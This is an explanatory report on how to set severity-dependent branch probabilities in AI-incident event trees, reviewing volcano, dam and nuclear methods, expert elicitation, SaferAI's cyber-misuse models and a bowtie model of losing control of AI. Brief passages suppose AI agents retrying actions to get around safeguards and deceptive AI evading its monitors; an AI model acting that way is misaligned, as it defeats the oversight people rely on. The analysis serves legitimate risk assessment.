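In a worked example, Newhall and Hoblitt imagine a town 10 km north of a restless volcano whose crater rim is lowest on the west side. In a VEI 3 eruption, a pyroclastic flow has a 0.3 chance of heading north and then about a 0.2 chance of reaching the town, or 0.06 in all. At VEI 4 or more, the rim hardly matters and flows travel farther, so the two probabilities become at least 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.56 in all. Eruptions of that size are only a third as likely as VEI 3 eruptions in the example, but if both produce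 pyroclastic flows equally often, the larger ones pose about three times as much risk to the town.

The probability at the last node barely changes with the size of the eruption. Anyone whom a pyroclastic flow reaches will almost certainly die, so the analysts use 0.95. For a resident who would leave if warned, and who has a 50% chance of being warned in time, multiplying the probabilities along the branch gives a risk of death from a VEI 3 pyroclastic flow of about 1 in 1,000.

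Past eruptions worldwide also show a fairly constant ratio between sizes, with each level from VEI 2 to VEI 7 about six times as common as the next one up. This corresponds to an exceedance ratio of about 0.17, although it describes eruption size, not harm. Most individual volcanoes have too few known eruptions to show this pattern, so analysts have to use the worldwide record.

Analysts can easily set the upper limit of the largest class too low. The emergency plan for Mount Vesuvius assumed a maximum expected eruption, but Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues calculated a 1–20% chance that the next eruption would exceed it (*Quantifying probabilities of volcanic events*, 2004). Marzocchi, Sandri and Selva later developed the method into a forecasting program that gives each node a probability distribution instead of a single number (*BET_EF*, 2008). To avoid setting the limit too low, dam engineers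 check whether adding one more interval at the top would change the total risk much.

Volcanologists do not claim much precision for these estimates. When Newhall and Hoblitt pushed their assumptions up or down, the final risk could change by more than a factor of ten, though it stayed within a factor of ten when they used only assumptions they considered likely. Public officials and loggers at Mount St. Helens said that such rough figures were still better than any they could produce themselves. This supports giving numbers under uncertainty, but Mount St. Helens has a long geological record.

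### An elicitation, step by step

NUREG-1150 used a formal procedure for expert judgement, which *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes as a response to criticism from two committees. One, chaired by Harold Lewis, faulted the Reactor Safety Study in 1978, and the other, under Herbert Kouts, reviewed a draft of NUREG-1150 in 1987. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list the procedure's principles, which include a diverse panel, training to counter bias and complete documentation.

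Suppose a software company wants to use this kind of procedure on the second node of the PocketOS tree, at several levels of potential loss. The organisers first choose the experts, who might include database engineers, incident responders and people from cloud providers. At least some of the experts should have had no part in designing the company's backups.

Then the organisers define the event and its conditions. For example, they might specify that an agent has deleted live data whose permanent loss would cost $1 billion, that nobody interrupted the command, and that containment means recovering the records within two days. They also state whether to assume that the backups survived. Simply asking "How likely is containment to fail in a large incident?" would be too vague. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that such conditions are hard to keep in mind, because an engineer judging whether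 erosion continues must assume that it has begun, even if it almost certainly never will.

In training, the experts then learn about common biases and practise on questions whose answers the organisers know, so that they can see how often the truth falls outside their ranges.

Each expert then works privately with an interviewer, who asks for a low value, a high value and finally a best estimate. In an invented example, an engineer answers 30%, 85% and 60% for the $1 billion loss, then repeats the exercise for losses of $1 million and $30 million.

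Next, the panel discusses the reasons for the answers. If one expert said 20% and another said 90%, the facilitator tries to find out whether they pictured the same situation. Perhaps the first expert assumed that the cloud provider keeps its own copies. The panel can then add a node for whether those copies exist, instead of averaging the two numbers. In NUREG-1150, the technical discussions came before the private interviews. Many later protocols also collect private estimates before the discussion, so that an influential colleague's number cannot shape everyone else's.

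After the discussion, the experts revise their estimates in private. They do not have to agree, because the remaining spread in their answers is evidence of epistemic uncertainty. NUREG-1150 gave its experts equal weight, but organisers can instead weight experts by their performance on test questions.

Finally, the experts write down their reasons. Dam-safety teams list the evidence that makes each event more likely and the evidence that makes it less likely. The Bureau of Reclamation advises the facilitator to have the team highlight the items that led to its estimate. For a severity-dependent branch, the record should also explain why the estimate at $1 billion differs from the one at $1 million, or why it doesn't. These records can be long. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) devotes a volume to issues inside the reactor vessel alone, and that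 volume contains only part of what the experts supplied.

Few AI companies could afford an exercise on that scale, but a smaller one is possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, and a later NRC letter records that it tried the guidance on a small elicitation about its method for analysing human error. In comments the NRC published, reviewers of NUREG-1150 called its disciplined use of expert opinion "an important advance over previous methods". They were praising the process, and core-damage accidents are too rare to show whether the resulting probabilities were accurate.

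### Anchoring, overconfidence and verbal scales

*Anchoring* is the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

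An expert who gives containment a 20% chance of failing in a small incident may start from 20% at the next severity level and adjust too little. The five estimates would then be closer together than the expert's knowledge warrants, which could make the constant-probability assumption look better supported than it is. Asking each expert about the levels in a different order, with other questions in between, should reduce the effect. Plotting the whole curve, as dam engineers do, is a useful check afterward, but a facilitator who shows the plot too early may encourage the experts to smooth it.

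Overconfidence makes ranges too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked people for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time. The ranges missed roughly 40% of the time, and about 20% of the time after training with feedback. Participants could learn from their errors because the questions had known answers. Experts on catastrophic AI incidents get no such feedback, so a narrow range deserves more suspicion at the top severity level than at the bottom.

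Verbal scales are meant to make branch probabilities easier to estimate. One that American dam engineers have used runs from "virtually impossible" (0.001) through "very unlikely" (0.01), "unlikely" (0.1) and "neutral" (0.5), then through matching steps to "virtually certain" (0.999). The words need fixed numbers because people interpret them so differently. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers interpreted such phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions.

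The scale is also coarse. Measured by ratio, 4% and 20% are both closest to the value for "unlikely", so an expert could choose that word for both, and a fivefold rise between severity levels would be lost. Verbal scales are therefore better for starting a discussion than for recording the final probability.

Both Newhall and Hoblitt and the Bureau of Reclamation warn that unnecessary branches can push an estimate down. For example, an expert who knows nothing about five successive nodes and assigns 50% to each will estimate the final outcome at about 3%, a figure that wrongly appears to be informed.

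### What carries over to AI incidents

Dam engineers' checks on load intervals carry over easily to AI severity bands. For each interval, the engineers usually choose a representative load, often the geometric mean of the two ends. They also compare the failure probabilities at the two ends and add intervals if the two differ a lot. For the "severe" band on the MIT scale, which runs from 100 to a million deaths, the representative incident would have a potential severity of about 10,000 deaths. Experts could also estimate the branch probability at each end of the band. If their estimates for the two ends were very different, the band would be too wide for a single probability.

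A fragility curve is harder to copy for AI incidents, because engineers can measure the load on a dam and have a physical model of its effects. The water level determines the pressure on the dam and largely determines the damage downstream. AI incidents have no agreed equivalent of water level, and the quantity that strains a barrier may differ from the quantity that makes the incident severe. An incident involving one $1 billion account might strain a support team less than one involving ten thousand $1,000 accounts, although its potential loss is a hundred times larger. For each barrier, the analyst would do better to identify what strains it, estimate the probability of failure at different levels of that strain, and separately estimate how the strain varies with potential severity.

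The nuclear approach may be more practical, since it needs only a description of the system's condition. After an undetected deletion, the relevant states might be "backups intact" and "backups destroyed". Suppose, with invented figures, that containment fails 20% of the time in the first state and 95% in the second, whatever the size of the incident. If small incidents destroy the backups 10% of the time and large ones 50%, containment fails in 27.5% of small incidents and 57.5% of large ones. If the tree has a node for the state of the backups before the containment node, severity changes the probabilities only at the backup node, and engineers can collect evidence for those probabilities by checking where the backups are.

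AI analysts also lack a physical check that dam engineers have. A higher flood can't be less dangerous to the same dam, so expert estimates that imply otherwise contain a mistake. A larger AI incident isn't necessarily harder to contain, since it may also attract more help. A dip in the elicited curve could therefore be an error or a real effect, and only the experts' written reasons can help analysts tell which.

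The biggest difference is that AI agents and human attackers can adapt to safeguards, while floods and volcanoes cannot. An AI agent that lacks permission for one action may try another, and a human attacker using AI can study the barrier in advance. A barrier that fails against 5% of single attempts would fail at least once in about 64% of incidents with 20 independent attempts (again, these figures are invented). Attempts that build on one another could succeed more often.

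An elicitation question for such a barrier therefore has to specify how many attempts the system can make, what it can learn from each, and whether anyone can stop it between attempts. If more capable systems cause larger incidents and make better use of repeated attempts, the branch probability will rise with severity even though the barrier is the same. The estimate will also go out of date sooner than one for a dam, because the next model may respond to the barrier in a way none of the experts had seen.

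## How published AI risk models set their branch probabilities

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built nine quantitative models of cyber attacks by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents the models, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains the method. The initiating event is an attempted attack, and each branch probability is the chance that the attacker completes the next step. A barrier fails each time the attacker completes a step, so the probability that the whole attack succeeds corresponds to q, the probability that an incident escapes.

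### SaferAI's six steps

The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The researchers keep those that are realistic, resemble past attacks and could be changed by AI. The nine that remain range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies.

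The second step is to break each scenario into four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, which adds up to $50 million of harm a year. The probability of success is the product of several branch probabilities. SaferAI takes the branches from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. SaferAI includes a tactic in the model only if failing at it would end the attack.

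Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each tactic given success at the previous one, rather than at all the earlier ones. These probabilities are the same if an attacker can reach a tactic only by completing everything before it. But the tactics in the model don't have to follow the order of a real attack, and attackers may use the same tactic several times, so conditioning only on the previous tactic could miss some dependence between steps. Experts also have to give one probability for all uses of a tactic, although the second use may be easier than the first.

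In the third step, the team estimates the risk without AI from past attack rates and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. To test the review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. It warned the reviewer that some values might be false but didn't say which. The reviewer objected to all three. The team had raised the chance that an attacker runs malicious code from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. It had cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he didn't expect this step to stop many attackers. It had also raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, but he only called the estimates "a little high". A review like this can probably catch large errors, but it provides weaker evidence about errors of 10 or 20 percentage points.

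In the fourth and fifth steps, the modelers connect the factors to benchmark scores and ask experts how AI would change the factors. In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation draws values for all the factors thousands of times to produce a distribution of annual harm. Each run takes the values for every factor from one randomly chosen expert's answers.

Each expert's answers need to stay together because averaging probabilities and damage estimates separately can change the expected loss. Suppose one expert expects attacks to succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage, and another expects 30% and $3 million (again, invented figures). Their expected losses per attempt are $100,000 and $900,000, which average $500,000. Averaging each factor first would give 20% of $2 million, or $400,000. The missing $100,000 is the covariance between the experts' probabilities and their damage estimates.

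### From benchmark scores to probabilities

SaferAI describes a future AI system by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, because experts can't observe how often criminals would succeed with a system that doesn't exist yet. It asks experts questions of the form "If X is the hardest coding task this AI can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to develop this type of malware?" An AI can "solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

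The models use two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities for which companies paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers combined four rankings by a language model and had an expert check part of the result. They chose five tasks from each benchmark, spread from easy to hard, and asked for an estimate of every factor at all five levels.

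Each branch therefore has up to five probabilities, one for each level of AI capability. An analyst would need a similar table for a branch that varies with severity, with potential severity in place of capability. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses in each round, with ranges and reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that one model takes up to a month of part-time work per expert. Asking for five severity levels as well would raise the 50 estimates to 250.

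To save effort, the researchers don't ask how AI would change a probability that is already at least 85% without it. This is reasonable for a single step, since even a rise from 85% to 100% would multiply the attacker's chance of success by only 1.18. Four such steps, though, could together multiply it by up to 1.9.

Using benchmarks also makes some of the dependence between branches explicit. If a more capable AI improves several steps of an attack, a higher score raises the probabilities of all those steps together. But the scores are useful only if the benchmark tests the relevant skill. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), yet the phishing scenario shows the largest increase in risk from the AI systems of October 2025. The simulated experts who supplied that estimate had to guess from hacking tasks how well an AI would write a deceptive email.

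### The human and simulated panels

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one model, in which a criminal group breaks into a small business through software exposed to the internet, steals its data and encrypts its files. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, a modified form of Delphi whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each question, the experts gave their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the range contained the truth. Between the two rounds of estimates, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

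The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the difference may arise because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a probability of 60% can't double, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. The smaller spread is therefore weak evidence that the experts knew more about the probabilities.

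Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It measures how experts respond to their peers, but not whether their ranges would contain the true values, because the whole group might be wrong. One expert gave the same estimate at all five capability levels for one factor, and another gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

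For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues simulated a panel of experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and took one round of estimates from each. They also ran this panel on the ransomware model to compare it with the human panel. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps can compound because the model multiplies its factors, so if all three quantities were 70% lower, the estimated harm would be 97% lower. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

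The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This could reflect real consensus, but five profiles of the same language model may be too similar. For an event tree, close agreement on the branch probabilities would be of limited value if the same panel greatly underestimated the damage at the ends of the paths.

The human panel's total risk estimate rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve, while the simulated panel's sometimes fell when the AI could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could still solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the humans may have been more consistent partly because they saw all the tasks at once.

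### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm is higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. At that time, the best scores were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates are generally even higher for a future AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues present these results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

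The two exceptions are state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated harm fell when attackers gained access to AI. The simulated experts partly explained this by saying that unreliable tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The rest of the explanation is how the simulation turns ranges into averages. For a quantity with lower bound a, most likely value m and upper bound b, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ransom without AI has bounds of $1 million and $27 million and a most likely value of $2 million. Its mean is $6 million. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $3 million but narrows the bounds to $1 million and $5 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The expert thinks the typical ransom has risen by half, but the expected ransom halves because the range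 no longer includes the largest payments. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges in this way.

No single factor explained most of the increase in harm across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers also measured how much knowing the value of one factor would change the distribution of total harm, and found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. The human panel, by contrast, disagreed most about quantities. Simulated experts with fairly uniform opinions supplied the estimates for eight of the nine models, so the result may be weak evidence of where human experts are most uncertain.

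### Whether damage depends on the chance of success

SaferAI's models represent severity as the damage per successful attack, in dollars. Damage is a separate node in the network, and its value depends on the AI's benchmark score. The score also affects the probability of success, so a more capable AI can increase both. The two are also linked across experts, because each simulation run uses one expert's answers throughout. But for a given expert and benchmark score, the simulation draws damage and the probability of success independently, so the damage an attack would do doesn't affect how hard it is to stop.

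Within each scenario, SaferAI therefore makes the constant-probability assumption. Its effect depends on how much the victims differ. If richer small businesses have better defences and pay larger ransoms, the model overstates the expected loss. But businesses that neglect their backups may also neglect their software updates, which would make the attacks most likely to succeed also the most expensive. The model would then understate the expected loss. The models also treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a partial success could raise the cost of recovery or make a later step harder, but their network leaves out both effects.

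The probability can vary between scenarios. Two pairs of models come closest to estimating the same branches at two severity levels. One pair covers ransomware attacks by the same class of criminals on small and large companies, and the other covers sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities by highly capable attackers. Murray and colleagues designed the pairs to test whether AI helps attackers move on to bigger targets.

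In the ransomware pair, AI greatly increased the estimated number of successful attacks on small companies but only modestly increased the number on large ones. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, while the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones. These results suggest that severity can matter, but they don't isolate a branch probability, since the number of successful attacks also depends on how many attackers there are and how often they try. An analyst could test the assumption directly by comparing the success probability of each step within each pair, though the estimates for three of the four models come only from simulated experts.

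The ranges that experts give for damage express uncertainty about the average, not the variation from one attack to the next. The final distribution can therefore support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but it can't give the probability that damage will exceed $1 billion in a particular year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling extreme losses separately because its method probably underestimates total risk when losses are heavy-tailed.

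### A bowtie model of loss of control

A preprint from June 2026 uses a bowtie diagram to model humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. Six threats, including recursive self-improvement, deceptive AI and malicious misuse, lead to this central event, which leads to six consequences. Each threat and each consequence has two or three barriers. Each probability has a low, a middle and a high value, which define a triangular distribution, and a simulation draws from these distributions 1,000 times. The resulting median probability of losing control is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

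The main figure is easy to reproduce from the preprint's appendix. Deceptive AI, for example, has a middle probability of 0.20, and the three barriers against it fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. Multiplying the four numbers gives 2.7%. The same calculation for all six threats gives a total of 12.4%, or 12.9% using the distributions' means instead of their middle values.

Adding the six paths is correct only if no two threats occur together, which the preprint assumes. But its highest values for the six threats add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. At the middle values, the assumption has little effect on the total. If the threats were independent, the chance that at least one led to loss of control would be 11.8%.

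Whether the barriers fail independently matters much more. An AI that can deceive the people who monitor it may also be able to get around its training, and some barriers, such as limits on computing power, appear on several paths. In the extreme case, the weaker barriers on a path would fail whenever the strongest one did, and deceptive AI would get past all three barriers 45% of the time instead of 13.5%. Making the same assumption for every threat, and still adding the paths' probabilities, raises the total from 12.4% to about 38%, even though each barrier's own failure probability stays the same.

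The interval is also narrow because the six threat probabilities are drawn independently, so a high value for one threat tends to be offset by a low value for another. In the preprint, setting all six to their lowest values gives a result of 8.2%, and setting all six to their highest gives 17.9%. That wider range is more informative if the same belief, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive, affects all six estimates. Even with independent draws, the ranges in the appendix should produce an interval of roughly 11% to 15%, slightly wider than the published one.

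The severity result has a more serious problem. The preprint scores each consequence on a ten-point scale and reports an expected severity of 1.85 "conditional on the top event", which is humans losing control. It cites this low score as evidence that the barriers after loss of control work well in most scenarios. The table below shows the score calculated from the appendix's middle values, assuming that loss of control has already happened.

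| Consequence | Severity score | Chance that all barriers fail | Score × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 8 | 0.225 | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 0.275 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 8 | 0.225 | 1.80 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 0.390 | 3.51 |
| Human disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 0.228 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 10 | 0.275 | 2.75 |
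| Total | | 1.62 | 14.1 |

The preprint's formula for expected severity includes the probability of losing control, 12.8%. Multiplying 14.1 by this probability gives 1.80, close to the reported 1.85. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives an average severity of about 14.5 once control is lost, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. The total is too high because the formula adds the consequences as if they were mutually exclusive, although their probabilities add up to 162%. The reported score is low mainly because the model's probability of losing control is low, so it is poor evidence that the later barriers work.

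The interval for severity, from 1.75 to 1.96, doesn't match the formula either. It extends about 6% on each side of its midpoint, while the interval for loss of control extends about 12%. Multiplying an uncertain probability by other uncertain numbers should make the result more uncertain in relative terms. The simulation may have held the probability of losing control fixed when it calculated severity.

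In this model, the failure probabilities after loss of control vary between consequences but don't consistently rise or fall with severity. Replacing all six with their average of 0.27 would change the total only from 14.1 to 14.0. The variation partly reflects how many barriers the diagram lists. Disempowerment or extinction has the least reliable barrier, a global emergency shutdown that fails 70% of the time, yet this outcome appears easier to prevent than economic breakdown because it has three barriers instead of two. Removing the third, international governance, would double the chance of failure to 0.455, so here too an extra branch lowers the estimate.

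The appendix draws these probabilities from books, surveys and reports rather than eliciting them from a panel, often noting that the source contains no direct figure and that the value is "inferred". The range of 50% to 70% for the barrier of isolating an AI from the outside world rests partly on informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it. The preprint also cites its agreement with expert estimates of AI risk as support, but it used some of the same estimates to choose its inputs, so the agreement provides little independent evidence.

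### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Other researchers avoid exact probabilities for each step. Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, uses broad bands for both likelihood and harm. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors systematically review an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. They trace the paths between the system and the harm in both directions, recording their assumptions, and then collect the estimates in a report card.

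In one approach, the likelihood of a scenario is the product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* contrasts this with its own approach, which estimates every step of an attack. The harm scale runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, within a matrix of ten levels.

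This structure lets an assessor estimate the last probability separately for severe and for catastrophic harm. But each likelihood band can span an order of magnitude or more, so the two severity levels can get the same band even when their probabilities differ. The verbal scales that dam engineers use can hide differences in the same way.

The methodology paper also describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that measures cost instead of probability. Using data on more than 12,000 cyber incidents, they looked for steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of each. Cost may be easier to observe than the chance of success, but an event tree would still need a way to convert a step's lower cost into a higher probability. SaferAI partly does this by letting experts consider costs when they estimate the number of attempts.

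### Checking the models against the world

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term and that researchers don't agree on what it should mean. After a workshop with 22 experts, they list elicitation and validation among the open problems, without trying to settle them. They see one advantage in Bayesian networks, which is that analysts can update a probability when new benchmark results, tests or incidents become available.

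One way SaferAI has proposed to check its numbers is to publish predictions before an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Another is to look for predicted changes in security companies' records. For example, one of its ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in the number of attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says the rise should be large enough for these companies to notice. But AI capabilities and criminal activity are changing at the same time, so a rise in attacks could have other causes.

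SaferAI's paired models offer a way to test whether a branch probability varies with severity, which the total number of attacks would not reveal. If security companies recorded both failed and successful attacks on small and large targets, analysts could compare the success rates with those in the models. Such records are rare, as Murray and colleagues note, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

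## What expert surveys imply about escalation from one severity level to the next

Some expert surveys cover several severity levels, so they may provide evidence on escalation. If the same panel estimates the chances of severe harm and catastrophic harm, dividing the second by the first gives an exceedance ratio. Whether that ratio belongs in an event tree depends on what the experts were estimating.

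### The Delphi study

Between September and November 2025, experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues spread 100 points over the severity levels to estimate harm over the next five years. For risks that could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told them to use the kind with the highest severity level. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic for reasons other than deaths or financial loss, such as a power failure across several countries or the lock-in of authoritarian rule.

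The experts answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. The table shows three risks with almost the same average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help develop weapons or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" is a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, and "false information" is the accidental spread of errors by AI.

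| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with mitigations | Chance of catastrophic harm given severe or worse, business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 0.28–0.78 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 0.21–0.51 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 0.17–0.41 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. The study's text gives the average probability only for the top level, but the average severity limits what the others can be. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines average severity as the sum of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. This equals 1 plus the probabilities of reaching at least levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. For dangerous capabilities, those four probabilities add up to 2.49. Subtracting 0.215 for level 5 leaves 2.275 for the other three. The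 probability of severe harm or worse (level 4 or higher) is the smallest of the three, so it can't be more than a third of that total, or 0.758. It also can't be less than 0.275, its value if the other two were both 1. The exceedance ratio at the top is therefore between 0.28 and 0.78.

The lower end of each range is unrealistic because it could be true only if the experts gave no points to "minor" or "substantial". Saeri and colleagues report that the experts gave considerable probability to the middle levels. But the ranges for the three risks overlap, so these figures alone can't establish that escalation to catastrophe is more likely for dangerous capabilities than for false information. The panels also differed, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities compared with 71 in false information.

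The averages rule out a constant ratio across the four steps from "negligible" to "catastrophic". For dangerous capabilities, that ratio would have to be 0.68, since 0.68 to the fourth power is about 0.215. The average severity would then be only 2.68, well below the reported 3.49. The ratios must therefore be higher, on the whole, at the lower steps than at the upper ones. The same is true of the other two risks.

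Mitigations also had a larger proportional effect at the highest severity level. For dangerous capabilities, the probability of catastrophic harm fell by about 44%. Across all the risks, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which implies that, for dangerous capabilities, the average probability of reaching the three lower thresholds fell by only about 12% to 19%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find the worst risks easier to reduce, but also that risks with high initial ratings have more room to fall.

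In these results, exceedance ratios could appear to fall with severity, and mitigations could appear to work best against catastrophes, even if the ratio for a single incident never changed.

### One incident or five years of them

The Delphi estimates are for harm over five years, while a branch probability is for one incident. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain that one interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher because it accumulates over users and days. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and they argue that this wording leaves unclear which event the probability refers to. They worry that a company could pick whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower risk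 class, which they call "risk hacking". They propose requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

The two kinds of probability are easy to convert if incidents are independent. Suppose n incidents begin during the period and each has probability p of reaching some severity level. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. The chance that at least one does is therefore

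P = 1 − exp(−np).

While np is small, P is almost equal to np, so doubling the number of incidents doubles the risk. As np grows, P levels off near 1. In the table below, which uses invented figures, each incident has a 1% chance of severe harm or worse and a 0.1% chance of catastrophic harm, so the exceedance ratio for a single incident is always 0.10.

| Incidents in five years (invented) | At least one severe or worse | At least one catastrophic | Ratio of the two |
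|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 0.63 |

With 1,000 incidents, severe harm is almost certain, so the ratio is almost equal to the five-year probability of a catastrophe. Less severe harms become almost certain with fewer incidents. If "substantial" harm is ten times as common as severe harm, its five-year probability is almost 100% with 100 incidents, and the ratio from substantial to severe is 0.63, compared with 0.15 from severe to catastrophic. A constant ratio per incident therefore produces five-year ratios that fall as severity increases, as in the Delphi study.

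This model can fit the Delphi averages. A constant ratio of about 0.38 per incident reproduces both business-as-usual figures for dangerous capabilities, and a ratio of about 0.25 reproduces both for false information. With mitigations, the ratio that fits dangerous capabilities is between 0.32 and 0.37. The 44% drop in the probability of catastrophe could therefore come from somewhat fewer incidents and a slightly lower chance of escalation at each of several steps. The Delphi results don't rule out a constant ratio, but they aren't evidence for one either, because a model with two adjustable numbers can easily match two averages.

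The fit also gives a reason to doubt that the experts thought about incidents this way. It implies only four or five incidents of at least "minor" severity from dangerous capabilities in five years, and about nine from false information. A single loss of $10,000 counts as minor, so the real numbers would surely be much higher, and anyone who counted incidents would have given almost no points to "negligible".

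Some of the estimated harm may not come from single incidents. During pilot testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. This suggests experts could add up losses over time, in which case a thousand frauds of $100 million each would count as a catastrophe even though none of them had escalated. The panel also gave environmental harm and unemployment more than a 10% chance of being catastrophic even with mitigations. Those harms can build up gradually, with no initiating event to start an event tree.

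To turn a five-year estimate into a branch probability p, the analyst needs to know the number of incidents n that the experts had in mind. For dangerous capabilities, a probability of 21.5% corresponds to np = 0.242. With 100 initiating events, p would be 0.24%. With 10,000, it would be 0.0024%. The experts gave no such number, so their answers are equally compatible with both conversions. A survey meant for an event tree should describe one incident and ask how far it would escalate, then ask separately how many such incidents to expect.

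### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about two levels of harm far above most of the Delphi scale. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks, who debated in teams while revising their estimates.

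Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The first two columns of numbers below give each group's median forecasts for events by 2100. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Hazard and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 0.25 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.18 |
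| Nuclear weapons, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 0.07 |
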